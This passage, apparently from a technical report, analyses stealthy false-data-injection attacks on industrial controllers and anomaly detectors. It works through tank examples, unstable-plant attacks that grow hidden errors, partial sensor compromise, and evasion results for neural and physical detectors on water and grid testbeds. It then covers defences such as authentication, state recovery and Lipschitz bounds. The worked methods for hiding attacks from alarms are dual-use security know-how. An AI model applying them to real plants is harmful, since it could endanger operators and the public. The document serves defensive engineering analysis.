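The estimator can matter more than the controller. If the tank's detector corrected its estimate by a fifth of the residual instead of half, the largest hidden error would fall from 5 to 2 °C. The same constant residual would produce true deviations of 2, 2.7 and 3 °C instead of 4, 5.5 and 6, and the cap for a fragile controller would fall from 14 to 11 °C. But the estimate would recover more slowly from ordinary disturbances, so residuals would be larger and there would be more false alarms unless the engineer raised the threshold.

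Two controllers can also perform alike in normal operation but differ under attack. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares two versions of one controller in a simulation of four connected water tanks. With true readings they perform the same, except that the optimised version has slightly less noise. When an attacker falsifies a sensor that the original version relies on heavily, the optimised version reduces the effect on the two worst-hit tanks and slightly increases it on the other two. Neither version is a neural network, so ordinary performance tests can miss differences in exposure to attack even between conventional controllers.

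There is less evidence about learned controllers. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares learned tuning of PID and MPC controllers with conventional control under drifting, noisy and frozen readings, but not under small, well-chosen errors.

### Plants that run away by themselves

Researchers disagree about whether alarms force an attacker to make small changes. Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, argue that an attacker of a neural controller should look for the smallest changes that work, because larger ones would set off alarms. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that the changes in an effective stealthy attack have to grow over time and cannot stay within a fixed bound. Much of the disagreement disappears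 once we specify whether changes are measured from the predicted value or the true one. In the silent attack on the tank, the readings stay within 1 °C of the prediction while moving further from the true temperature.

That distance can grow without limit only for some plants. For linear plants with a standard estimator, the 2021 vulnerability analysis states that a stealthy attacker can cause arbitrarily large hidden errors only if the plant is unstable without control. The tank with a factor of 1.1 is unstable without control.

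Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, analyse an attack that makes use of such instability. The attacker subtracts an offset s from the true readings and lets it grow exactly as a deviation in the uncontrolled plant would. On that tank, this means s(k+1) = 1.1s(k). The reported temperature x − s then obeys

x(k+1) − s(k+1) = 1.1[x(k) − s(k)] + 0.1u(k)

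This is the tank's own equation, so the reported temperature behaves like that of a normal tank. The controller holds it near the setpoint while the true temperature drifts away by s. An offset that starts at 0.01 °C passes 10 °C after 73 steps, and the only irregularity in the data is the initial jump of 0.01 °C. The calculation of s doesn't use the controller's gain, so for linear plants with linear controllers, the attacker can design the attack without knowing anything about the controller.

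In a nonlinear plant, the right offset also depends on the plant's true state, which the attacker has to estimate. Errors in the estimate disturb the reported trajectory, which a detector could notice. But the controller responds to these disturbances as it would to any others, so one that quickly returns the plant to its setpoint also quickly returns the reported data to normal and leaves the detector less evidence of the attack. This is a second way good control can increase exposure. The damage itself comes from the plant's instability, and a plant that diverges faster reaches an unsafe state sooner.

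The researchers tested this in simulation on an upright pendulum and a lane-keeping car, both with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. On the pendulum, the attack drove the rod into an unsafe position. The residuals stayed near their normal level when the attacker's estimates were accurate and grew as the estimates got worse.

For a nonlinear controller, the proof requires that the slope of the controller's response not change too abruptly as its input changes. A fragile network could well fail this condition, and small disturbances in the reported data might then cause large swings that would trigger a detector. Failing the condition doesn't reliably protect the system, because the proof's conditions are sufficient for a stealthy attack but not necessary. Still, this suggests that a fragile controller may be less predictable for the attacker as well as the engineer.

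*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* proves a related result for nonlinear plants in general. It considers two copies of a plant that start in slightly different states. If the copies converge quickly under control but move apart without it, an attacker who controls all the sensors can cause arbitrarily large deviations while leaving arbitrarily little evidence.

### Stable process plants

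These results carry over only partly to the process industries, where many plants settle by themselves. On the original tank, with its factor of 0.9, the offset s would shrink by a tenth at each step and the attack would fade. The attacker would have to maintain a residual instead, so the 5 °C limit would apply again. Khazraei and colleagues say that stability without control can protect a system, although they leave the formal analysis to others. The pendulum results are therefore not a good reason to avoid fast controllers on stable plants. The trade-off between following true readings and following false ones does apply to stable plants, but its effect on the tank is at most 2 °C.

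However, if a plant is stable only near its normal operating point, a fragile controller can be much more dangerous than you would expect from the 14 °C cap. Suppose a reaction starts in the tank above +10 °C and adds 0.3 °C per step for every degree beyond that, and the detector's model includes the reaction. Under the silent attack, the tank's temperature still stops rising at 4 °C with the low-gain controller and at 6 °C with the integral controller, so the reaction never starts with either.

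A fragile network with W above 18 lets the attacker push the true temperature past 10 °C. If the attacker then holds the model's estimate at 9 °C, the model predicts no reaction, although one is under way in the tank. The hidden error then grows by about a fifth at each step, while the thermometer still reads a steady +8 and no alarm sounds. Once the tank is more than 25 °C above its setpoint, the reaction produces more heat than full cooling can remove.

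## When only some of the sensors are falsified

The heated tank has had one thermometer so far, so an attacker who could falsify it controlled everything the plant knew about the temperature. Most plants have many sensors, and an attacker may reach only a few of them. In a partial compromise, the attacker can report anything on a set F of channels, and the rest stay honest:

reported reading on channel i = any value if i is in F, and the true measurement otherwise

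An attacker who controls only some of the sensors can change those readings by any amount but can't change the rest. Research on adversarial examples usually considers attackers who can change every input, but only by up to ε.

### Why attackers often control only part of a plant

Engineers usually divide a process plant into stages, such as intake, chemical dosing and filtration in a water treatment plant. Each stage typically has its own controller, wired to its own sensors. An attacker who breaks into the dosing controller can falsify the acidity reading but not the filter pressures. A simple PID loop reads one sensor, so the attacker controls either all of its input or none of it. A learned controller that coordinates several stages would receive both true and false readings.

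An attacker can also falsify the readings that reach one control layer but not another. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) describes a local control loop wired directly to the process and, above it, a supervisory system that receives measurements over links open to attack. Learned systems that choose setpoints belong to the upper layer. An attacker on those links could mislead such a system while the PID loops below it still received true readings. The loops would then hold the process accurately at a badly chosen setpoint.

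*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) calls partial compromise the most practical setting for attacks on power grids, because an outside attacker rarely controls every channel. Several earlier attacks generated a complete set of false measurements, which requires write access to every sensor. Some of those values may not even come from sensors, because control centres can fill gaps with their own estimates, which nobody can alter from the communication links.

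A good objection to assuming partial compromise, however, is that an attacker with access to the network that carries the sensor data may be able to falsify all of it, as Khazraei and Pajic (2020) point out in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*. If every stage sends its readings over one unprotected network, an engineer shouldn't count on any of them being genuine. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attackers by what they know, what data they can observe and what data they can change. It helps to separate observing from changing because an attacker might observe a whole plant but be able to change only two of its readings.

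### A controller with thirty inputs

A controller that reads many channels gives an attacker more places to act. Suppose each channel independently has a 1% chance of being open to the attacker. A PID loop with one sensor then has a 1% chance of being exposed, while a network with thirty inputs has a 26% chance that at least one is exposed. Real channels share equipment, so the true figure would be lower. Anand and colleagues use the smallest number of components an attacker must compromise as a proxy for how likely an attack is. By that measure, an attack is more likely on a controller that one false input can badly mislead than on one that requires ten.

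The other readings are still honest, though, and may dilute the false one. How much they do so depends on the controller's sensitivity to each channel. If wᵢ is the change in output per unit of change in channel i, and the attacker can change that channel by up to εᵢ, then

largest change in output = sum of |wᵢ|εᵢ over the channels in F

This is exact for a linear controller and roughly right for a network when the changes are small.

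Suppose the tank has thirty exact thermometers, and compare two controllers that read all of them. The averaging controller sets the heater to −2 times the average reading, so its sensitivity to each channel is 1/15. The mixed controller sets the heater to the sum of 14 readings minus the sum of the other 16. With true readings, both set the heater to −2x, as the low-gain controller does, but the mixed controller is 15 times as sensitive to each channel. The table shows where the tank settles when the attacker shifts some readings by 1 °C, each in the more harmful direction. It doesn't account for alarms.

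| Thermometers falsified | Averaging controller | Mixed controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 °C | 0.33 °C |
| 6 | 0.13 °C | 2 °C |
| 15 | 0.33 °C | 5 °C |
| 30 | 0.67 °C | 10 °C |

When errors are small, the mixed controller is dangerous only if the attacker controls many channels. Partial compromise therefore removes much of the fragility that comes from many inputs acting together, but it doesn't limit the size of each error. If an attacker can make one thermometer report 50 °C below the setpoint, the averaging controller's tank settles only 1.1 °C too warm, while the mixed controller's tank ends up nearly 20 °C too warm, as if the attacker controlled every sensor.

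The two controllers behave identically on accurate data, so neither an engineer's tests nor training in a simulator with perfect sensors would favour one over the other. Sensor noise would favour the averaging controller, because it makes the mixed controller's output 15 times noisier.

A real network's thirty inputs would rarely all measure the same thing. In the battery controller studied by Broda-Milian and colleagues, for example, only one of the 31 inputs gives the battery's charge, so the others can't dilute a false charge reading the way 29 accurate thermometers can dilute a false temperature. Other inputs may still contradict a false reading, as when the reported sunshine is strong but the solar panels produce nothing. A detector can raise an alarm when it finds such a contradiction, but a controller trained only on consistent data can't be expected to respond to it sensibly.

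Even well-designed averaging can make an estimate depend mostly on one sensor. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), a simulated cart that balances a pole has its position estimated from an average of wheel encoder and camera readings, weighted to minimize noise. If one of two sensors has half the other's typical error, this rule gives it 80% of the weight, which also makes it the more useful one to falsify.

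Murguia and colleagues note that an analysis assuming the attacker controls every sensor gives the worst case, but can't show how exposed the plant is to attacks on particular sensors.

### A second thermometer

The tank with one thermometer now has a second that the attacker cannot reach. The controller still uses the first. An alarm sounds when the two readings differ by more than 1 °C, and the limit alarm now also covers the second thermometer. Both readings are exact unless someone falsifies them.

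The attacker can still write any value to the first thermometer, but must now stay within 1 °C of the true temperature to avoid detection. By imposing this small error budget, the honest thermometer also stops the reading from slowly drifting 6 °C from the true temperature, which a residual alarm would allow.

As calculated earlier, errors within this budget can make the three original controllers' tanks at most 1 °C too warm if the offset is constant and 1.15 °C if it varies. Suppose instead an attacker can make a fragile controller give any heater command with an error of at most 1 °C. The attacker can then heat the tank to 8 °C above its setpoint in five steps and hold it there, just below the temperature at which the unfalsified thermometer would set off the limit alarm.

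| What limits a silent attacker | Integral controller | Fully steerable controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 °C | 20 °C | 1 |
| Residual alarm and limit alarm | 6 °C | 14 °C | 2.3 |
| Honest second thermometer and limit alarm | 1.15 °C | 8 °C | 7 |

Fragility adds about 7 °C to the worst case with the second thermometer, compared with 8 °C with the residual alarm. But it matters much more here than in either of the other cases relative to what the same attacker could do to an ordinary controller. The second thermometer reduces the integral controller's worst case by about four fifths and the fragile controller's by less than half. An engineer who calculated its benefit for a PID loop and then replaced the loop with a fragile network would badly overestimate the protection.

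Lowering the alarm threshold might not help much either. With a threshold of half a degree, the integral controller's worst case would fall by half, to about 0.6 °C, but the fragile controller's would stay at 8 °C as long as a half-degree error could still steer it.

Noise limits how low the comparison threshold can be. If each thermometer had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, a 1 °C threshold would cause a false alarm about every 13 steps. Reducing that to one in 81 steps, the rate in the earlier example, would require a threshold of 1.4 °C.

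A controller that is fragile only when many inputs are changed together would not reach 8 °C here, because the attacker controls a single channel. To reach 8 °C, a network that otherwise behaves like the low-gain controller would have to add 24 units of heat in response to a 1 °C error on that channel. This is possible, but engineers would probably notice such sensitivity in ordinary operation. The danger is greater if a group of channels is open to attack and each is paired with an unfalsified sensor that limits its error to 1 °C.

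### Which sensors are enough to hide an unlimited error

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, asked when an attacker with only some of the sensors can destabilise a plant without being caught. They considered a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement, as the tank's detector does. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition. (Mo later reported that the proof of one theorem was wrong but that the theorem was correct, and posted a sketch of a new proof.)

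Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition for a broad class of detectors based on residuals. Let the matrix A describe how the plant's state changes by itself from one step to the next, and let C describe how the sensors measure it. An eigenvector v of A is a pattern of deviations that keeps its proportions while its size changes by a factor λ at each step. An attacker can make the hidden error grow without limit, while raising the alarm probability only slightly, if and only if

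1. the plant is unstable, which here means that some λ has a magnitude of at least 1;
2. for at least one eigenvector v with such a λ, every sensor that responds to v is in F, or supp(Cv) ⊆ F;
3. false data that avoid detection can push the hidden error into the pattern v.

The tank with a factor of 1.1 meets the first requirement. Both of its thermometers respond to its temperature, so the attacker has to falsify both. If the attacker falsifies only one, the detector can also check the honest one against the model. The honest thermometer's residual is the true temperature minus the estimate, which is the hidden error, so an alarm with a threshold of 1 °C sounds as soon as the hidden error passes 1 °C. The same check lowers the original tank's limit from 5 to 1 °C.

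Honest sensors elsewhere in the plant help only if they respond to the instability. Suppose liquid from the unstable tank flows into a second, stable tank:

q(k+1) = 0.9q(k) + 0.1p(k)

Here p and q are the deviations of the first and second tanks. When p grows by a tenth at each step, q eventually grows at the same rate and stays half as large. If an attacker falsified only the first tank's thermometer, a growing hidden error there would soon show up in the second tank's unfalsified readings. If the unstable tank came second instead, the error would not show up in the first tank's readings. In a plant built in stages, then, unfalsified sensors downstream can reveal an attack upstream, but upstream sensors can reveal an attack downstream only if something flows or feeds back from the later stage.

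The condition doesn't depend on the controller. When it holds, the attacker can eventually mislead a PID controller as badly as a neural network, so fragility adds little. When it fails, the attacker can hide only a limited error in the estimate, but this doesn't protect a learned controller that reads the thermometer directly instead of using the estimate. In the example with two thermometers, the monitoring model's estimate could be within 1 °C of the true temperature while a fragile controller held the tank 8 °C too warm.

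Readings can also be protected at certain times instead of on certain sensors. Jovanov and Pajic consider sensors that occasionally attach an authentication code, which an attacker without the secret key cannot forge. Attaching a code to every message can overload a small network. But if all the sensors authenticate a few consecutive readings at regular intervals, a stealthy attacker can no longer make the error grow without limit, even with control of every channel the rest of the time. The number of consecutive readings needed depends on the plant, and the tank with a factor of 1.1 needs one. If one reading in ten is authenticated and the attacker knows which, the largest error the attacker can hide on that tank is about 2.5 °C. In three automotive examples, authenticating less than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

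### Recovering the true state

With enough honest sensors, a plant may be able to work out its true state despite the false ones. Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for a linear plant with a known model and no noise, in which the attacker controls an unknown but fixed set of sensors and can report values of any size. An estimator can recover the state from T steps of readings, whichever q sensors are false, if and only if

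|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states. The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between the two states at some point in the T steps. If only 2q sensors would differ, half of them could match one state and half the other, and nobody could tell which half was false.

It follows that q must always be less than half the number of sensors, p. For almost all linear plants, the maximum is p/2 − 1, rounded up, after as many time steps as the plant has state variables. Two thermometers can show that one is false but not which one. Three are enough to correct one false reading, and thirty are enough to correct 14. The sensors don't have to measure the same quantity, because the plant model connects them, but the exact condition has to hold for the plant in question. If only one of thirty sensors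 responds to a particular vessel and that sensor is false, the vessel's state can't be recovered.

Their ideal estimator searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. This search becomes impractical for large plants, so they also propose a faster approximation. On a random simulated plant with 20 sensors, the approximation recovered every starting state they tried when fewer than six sensors were false, even though the false values were 20 times as large as the state. The theoretical maximum for almost all such plants is nine false sensors.

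A learned controller that takes raw readings doesn't get this protection automatically. The mixed controller has 30 thermometers, enough to identify and correct 14 false ones, yet a single false reading can make it overheat the tank by 20 °C. Some systems add a recovery step before the network. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), a fault-tolerant front end selects the temperature that a learned heating and cooling controller receives. *MDRC* (2026) describes a state-recovery defence for traffic signals with corrupted sensors.

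Recovery doesn't make a fragile controller safe, because real sensors are noisy. Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier work showing that when the noise has a known limit and few enough sensors are false, the worst error in the recovered state is proportional to the noise. Recovery thus reduces an arbitrarily large error on a few channels to a small error in the state, and a fragile controller handles small errors badly. Suppose the tank has three thermometers, one of them false, and the controller uses the middle reading. If the other two are each within 0.3 °C of the true temperature, the middle reading is too. With the low-gain controller, the tank then ends up at most 0.2 °C off. If very small errors can steer the controller, the attacker might still be able to drive the tank towards the limit alarm, but can only move the middle reading between the two correct thermometers' readings, which may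 be close together.

If half or more of the sensors are falsified, training a better network can't restore the missing information. Fawzi and colleagues show that controlling a plant despite falsified sensors is in some sense equivalent to recovering its state. Control here must mean more than keeping the plant stable, since the original tank stays stable under a controller that ignores its thermometers, even though that controller would do nothing about warm liquid.

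Khazraei and Pajic found that an attacker who controls too many sensors may be able to cause unlimited errors in this kind of estimator without being detected, even if the plant is stable, which is impossible with an ordinary Kalman filter. The estimator calculates the state separately from each batch of readings, so a new estimate need not agree with the previous one. Checking successive estimates against the plant model, or authenticating readings from time to time, limits this attack.

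### Experiments that falsify a few inputs

Saleh and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, an attack on a learned traffic-signal controller. The attacker observes only one road into the junction and can send false reports only through a single, limited channel. Saleh and colleagues consider this the realistic case and know of no earlier study of it for traffic signals. Earlier attacks assumed much wider access, such as the complete traffic state or many cooperating vehicles.

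*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an attack did more damage when it concentrated its errors on particular inputs than when it spread the same total error evenly. This supports the idea that learned controllers can be much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learning agent that searched for damaging attacks on a simulated power grid consistently chose the same subset of connection points to falsify. Its attacks were simple enough to detect easily, and one exploited a numerical flaw in the simulator.

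No published experiment seems to have tested a learned controller in a chemical, water or heating plant with only one or a few of its inputs falsified. Broda-Milian and colleagues let their attacker change any of the battery controller's inputs within a limit, though weather forecasts, prices and battery readings could easily come from separate sources.

An engineer could run the missing test in simulation by searching, one input at a time, for the false values that move the plant furthest from its setpoint without setting off an alarm. The first search would cover the input's whole range, and the second only values close to the true one. Comparing the results with those of the same searches on a conventional controller would show the added risk for each input. Thirty inputs would take thirty searches of each kind, and testing every pair would take 435.

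## When the anomaly detector is itself a neural network

In the examples so far, any neural network has been in the controller, and a simple test on residuals has raised the alarm. A plant can also use PID loops for all its control and a neural network to detect attacks from their data. An attacker who can write any sensor value but must avoid detection then needs readings that this network does not flag. Adversarial examples against the detector can therefore matter even if no controller is fragile.

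### Learning what normal looks like

Many learned detectors work by reconstruction. Engineers train a network, often a type called an autoencoder, to take in a set of readings and output the same readings, using only data from normal operation. The network learns the patterns in those data, such as a flow that rises when a pump starts, and it reproduces readings that break these patterns less accurately. The detector then calculates

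average error = (1/n) × sum of (reading − reconstructed reading)² over all n sensors

and raises an alarm when this passes a threshold, often after averaging over several time steps. This approach requires no hand-built plant model and no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant.

Averaging over many sensors can hide a large error in one of them. Suppose a detector reads 82 sensors, each scaled so that its normal range runs from 0 to 1. The squared error is normally 0.01 per sensor, and the alarm threshold for the average is 0.02. If the other 81 errors stay normal, the squared error on one sensor can reach 82 × 0.02 − 81 × 0.01 = 0.83 without an alarm. That reading can be 0.91 away from its reconstruction, which is almost the sensor's whole normal range. Averaging would allow this even if the network were not fragile.

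### Hiding attacks on two water systems

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested whether false data could hide an attack that was already disturbing a water system. The study's design is still useful because it limits how many sensors the attacker can change. The data came from a simulated distribution network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82.

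The researchers compared three ways of hiding an attack. The first replays old readings. The second uses full knowledge of the detector, and the third uses only recordings of normal operation. They measured the detector's recall, the share of attacked time steps that it flags. The table gives the results when the attacker controls every sensor.

| Concealment | Recall, simulated network | Recall, WADI |
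|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay of old readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| Based on normal recordings only | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Based on full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |

An attacker who can write arbitrary sensor values doesn't need adversarial examples, because replaying recorded normal readings hides the attack at least as well and takes no computation.

Replay worked much less well when the attacker controlled fewer sensors. On the simulated network, replaying some of the readings usually made recall higher than with no concealment, because the old readings contradicted the current ones. Recall did fall when the attacker replayed 40 of the 43 sensors, and it fell to 0.36 when the attacker replayed only the sensors attached to one local controller. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails to conceal an attack unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but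 the one-controller result is an exception. Replay also lowered recall on WADI with as few as three well-chosen sensors.

A small number of sensors was much more useful to an attacker who knew the detector. An attacker with full knowledge cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of WADI's 82 sensors, so the unaltered readings gave little protection. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector, and could see and change only the sensors on one local controller, still cut recall to 0.45.

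The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the disturbances without concealment and none with it, although in this test the attacker could change every sensor. This is good evidence that such attacks work on real equipment. However, the detector was not very good even without concealment, missing about a third of the time steps under attack in the WADI data.

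Hardening a detector of this kind is difficult. The usual defence is to train a network on adversarial examples, but Erba and colleagues point out that this does not apply to a detector trained only on normal data. A plant could instead use a classifier trained on both normal and attack data. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data for such classifiers and report 95% accuracy on test data that included recorded attacks at SWaT, a water treatment testbed. But about 88% of the test data came from normal operation, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would have been about 88% accurate. The recorded attacks were also not designed to evade the new classifiers.

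### Recent tests of learned detectors

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control one to four of the 17 channels on a hydraulic test rig. The attacker wants to change a second model's prediction, for example to make a degraded cooler look healthy. A simple statistical detector caught 82.8% of random errors in single channels. But in 64.7% of the combinations of channels and prediction examined, an attacker who introduced only small errors could shift the prediction while barely changing the detector's output. The detector monitored only 8 of the 85 independent patterns in the data, and no such combinations remained when it monitored all of them.

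Two neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind spots on the same rig, but they responded very weakly to some changes. Attacks that exploited these weak responses found 24 to 39 vulnerable combinations in each round of testing. Random errors, which engineers often use to test detectors, therefore poorly predict what a detector will miss under attack.

Neural detectors may not be the best choice even against attackers who don't adapt to them. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The simulated disturbances considered here stayed within normal limits, so a limit alarm would have missed them. With detectors set to flag 0.1% of normal data, classical statistical methods detected six of the seven kinds of disturbance every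 time, while neural methods reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better on only two. On the real facility's data, detection rates changed unevenly, and neural methods again did worst. Blakely did not optimise the disturbances against the detectors, so the comparison measures ordinary performance rather than fragility.

### Whether physical checks do better

Engineers can also write checks by hand, using the physics of the plant or the logic of its controllers. At SWaT, one rule requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after a tank's level falls to 500 mm. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested such rules alongside a neural detector. Changing the sensor readings by 1% cut the neural detector's recall from 0.86 to 0.53. When the researchers made larger changes and falsified the reported states of valves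 and pumps, the rules caught 88% of the false data. An attacker who took the rules into account got past both the rules and the neural detector, cutting the detector's accuracy to about 40%. This attacker could learn only whether data passed the rules, not what the rules were.

Newer physical checks have done well against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had a language model write about twenty physical relations for a simulated water network and test each one against normal data. The best resulting detectors flagged an average of 87% of the time steps under attack, compared with 35% for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. The share of alarms that were correct was similar. The statistical and neural detectors often caught the start of an attack but stopped detecting it once the attacker began to hide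 it.

This is probably because some physical relations vary very little. Two thermometers in the same tank might each range over 10 °C in a day but never differ by more than half a degree. A 2 °C error in one is small compared with the daily range but large compared with the usual difference. To hide it, the attacker would have to falsify the second thermometer too, and any other reading that a check relates to the first. However, the concealment in these tests dates from a competition in 2016 and 2017, so nobody has shown that the new checks would stop an attacker who knew about them.

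*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a check against an attacker who knows about it. A network predicts how much longer an aircraft engine will last, and the check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The check reduced a covert attacker's success rate on healthy engines from 0.529 to 0.046. A purely statistical detector and adversarial training of the network each failed in about half of cases. Checking only against a fixed range of physically possible values did not prevent the attacks. The check has to be tight, and industrial plants may have few quantities as predictable as an engine's age.

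*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* provides a clear counterexample. Its attacker knows neither the grid's layout nor its detectors. The attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time on average, across cases where the attacker controlled 10% to 100% of the sensors. It evaded two conventional residual tests, which use the grid's physical equations, 83% and 86% of the time.

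The value of a physical check depends heavily on how many honest sensors it can use. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured this with street counters in Melbourne. Their check relies on the fact that people who walk into a junction must also leave it, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations. It reduced the largest error an attacker could hide by 54% when one counter was false, but by only 19% when a third of them were. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, likewise argue that detection depends more on what a detector observes than on the type of model. Physical checks therefore seem better than neural detectors where they tie a vulnerable sensor closely to honest ones, but neither is safe against an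 attacker who controls most of the related readings.

### Fragile controllers and fragile detectors

Controller fragility increases the damage done by each hidden change. Detector fragility increases how much an attacker can hide. For a small change on one channel, let c be the change in the controller's output per unit of false reading, and m the change in the detector's score. If the alarm sounds when the score has risen by τ, then

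largest hidden effect on the output = (τ/m) × c

The first factor, the largest change the attacker can hide, depends only on the detector, and the second depends only on the controller. If one fragile network doubled c and another halved m, the hidden effect would be four times as large. Chebolu and colleagues rank groups of channels by a version of the ratio m/c, although they measure harm to a prediction rather than harm to a plant.

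Suppose a neural network replaces the heated tank's original test, which raised an alarm when the residual passed 1 °C. The network still catches ordinary errors above 1 °C, but the attacker can find false readings that it accepts even though they differ from the model's prediction by up to R °C. The largest hidden error is then 5R °C instead of 5 °C. The limit alarm at ±8 °C still works. The table compares the integral controller with a neural controller that the attacker can push to any heater command with a tiny change in the reading.

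| R | Hidden error | Integral controller | Fully steerable controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 5 °C | 6 °C | 14 °C | 8 °C |
| 2 °C | 10 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C | 8 °C |
| 3 °C | 15 °C | 18 °C | 20 °C | 2 °C |
| 4 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 °C |

At R = 2, the detector's and controller's weaknesses together let the attacker overheat the tank by the full 20 °C that the heater can cause, which neither weakness allows alone. At R = 3, the attacker can overheat it by 18 °C even with no neural network in the control loop. At R = 4, the controller's fragility no longer adds any risk, because the detector is so weak that the attacker effectively has unlimited write access, and the original argument applies again.

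As with a fragile controller, engineers could easily miss such gaps in a detector with hundreds of inputs.

The table may also overstate how easily the two weaknesses combine, because the same false reading has to pass the detector and steer the controller. In some plants the attacker can avoid this problem. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested reads what local controllers report to the supervisory system, not what the controllers receive. An attacker who can falsify the two sets of values separately can send the controller any value and the detector a plausible one, which makes the detector's fragility very important and the controller's almost irrelevant.

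Making the controller robust reduces c but does not change m or τ, because the detector is a separate network with its own weights and training data. If an engineer replaces the steerable network with one that behaves like the low-gain controller even under attack, the worst case falls from 14 to 4 °C when R = 1. When R = 3, it is still 12 °C, and further training of the controller would not reduce the 15 °C of hidden error.

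The simplest remedy is to keep the old residual test at 1 °C running alongside the neural network and let either one raise an alarm. The attacker then has to pass both, so the worst case is no higher than in the first row of the table. A fragile detector makes the tank less safe only if it replaces a better test, or if operators trust it enough to loosen their other alarms.

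## What making a controller robust to small errors achieves

A simple residual test running beside a learned detector makes up for the detector's blind spots, but a fragile controller has to be made less sensitive to small errors. Engineers can train the network against harmful errors, limit how sharply its output changes with its input, or prove how the whole control loop will behave. All three methods deal with errors of limited size, so none of them stops an attacker who can write any sensor value.

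### Training against harmful errors

Adversarial training exposes the network, while it is still learning, to the worst errors that a search can find. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over true readings s of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, s + δ)]

For a controller, the loss might be the change in its command or the reward it gives up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search can only approximate the inner maximum, so training reduces a figure that may lie below the true worst case. Adversarial training therefore gives no guarantee. The paper also describes a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks, then weakens when someone searches harder. Adversarial training can also worsen performance in normal operation, as with the battery controller that used more electricity afterwards.

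Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may be very hard to mislead even if nobody can prove it. The tank's high-gain controller is the opposite case, because anyone can prove that an error of half a degree moves its heater by at most 5 units, but that is a large change.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A controller's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in its range. If an engineer knows L, a bound on the command follows in one line:

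|π(r) − π(y)| ≤ L|r − y| ≤ Lε

An upper bound on L is easy to calculate for a simple network. Each linear layer can enlarge a change in its input by at most some factor, and most activation functions do not enlarge it further, so multiplying the layers' factors together gives a bound for the whole network. For a network trained in the ordinary way, this bound is usually far larger than L. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if no input change is doubled at every layer.

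Engineers therefore control the factors during training. They can penalize large factors, which brings the network close to the limit without enforcing it. To enforce it exactly, they can compute the weights from a formula that always respects the limit, or restrict each training step to permitted weights. The standard attention layer, which language models use, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does not apply to it without changes.

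The guarantee weakens quickly as the allowed error grows. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* limits its reactor controller to L = 3.5. The controller's command, the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, can vary by 0.5 mol/L, and each measured concentration has a permitted range 0.4 mol/L wide. For an error as large as that range,

3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 > 0.5

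The bound allows almost three times the largest change the controller can make, so it rules nothing out. It stops being informative once the error reaches 0.14 mol/L, about a third of the range.

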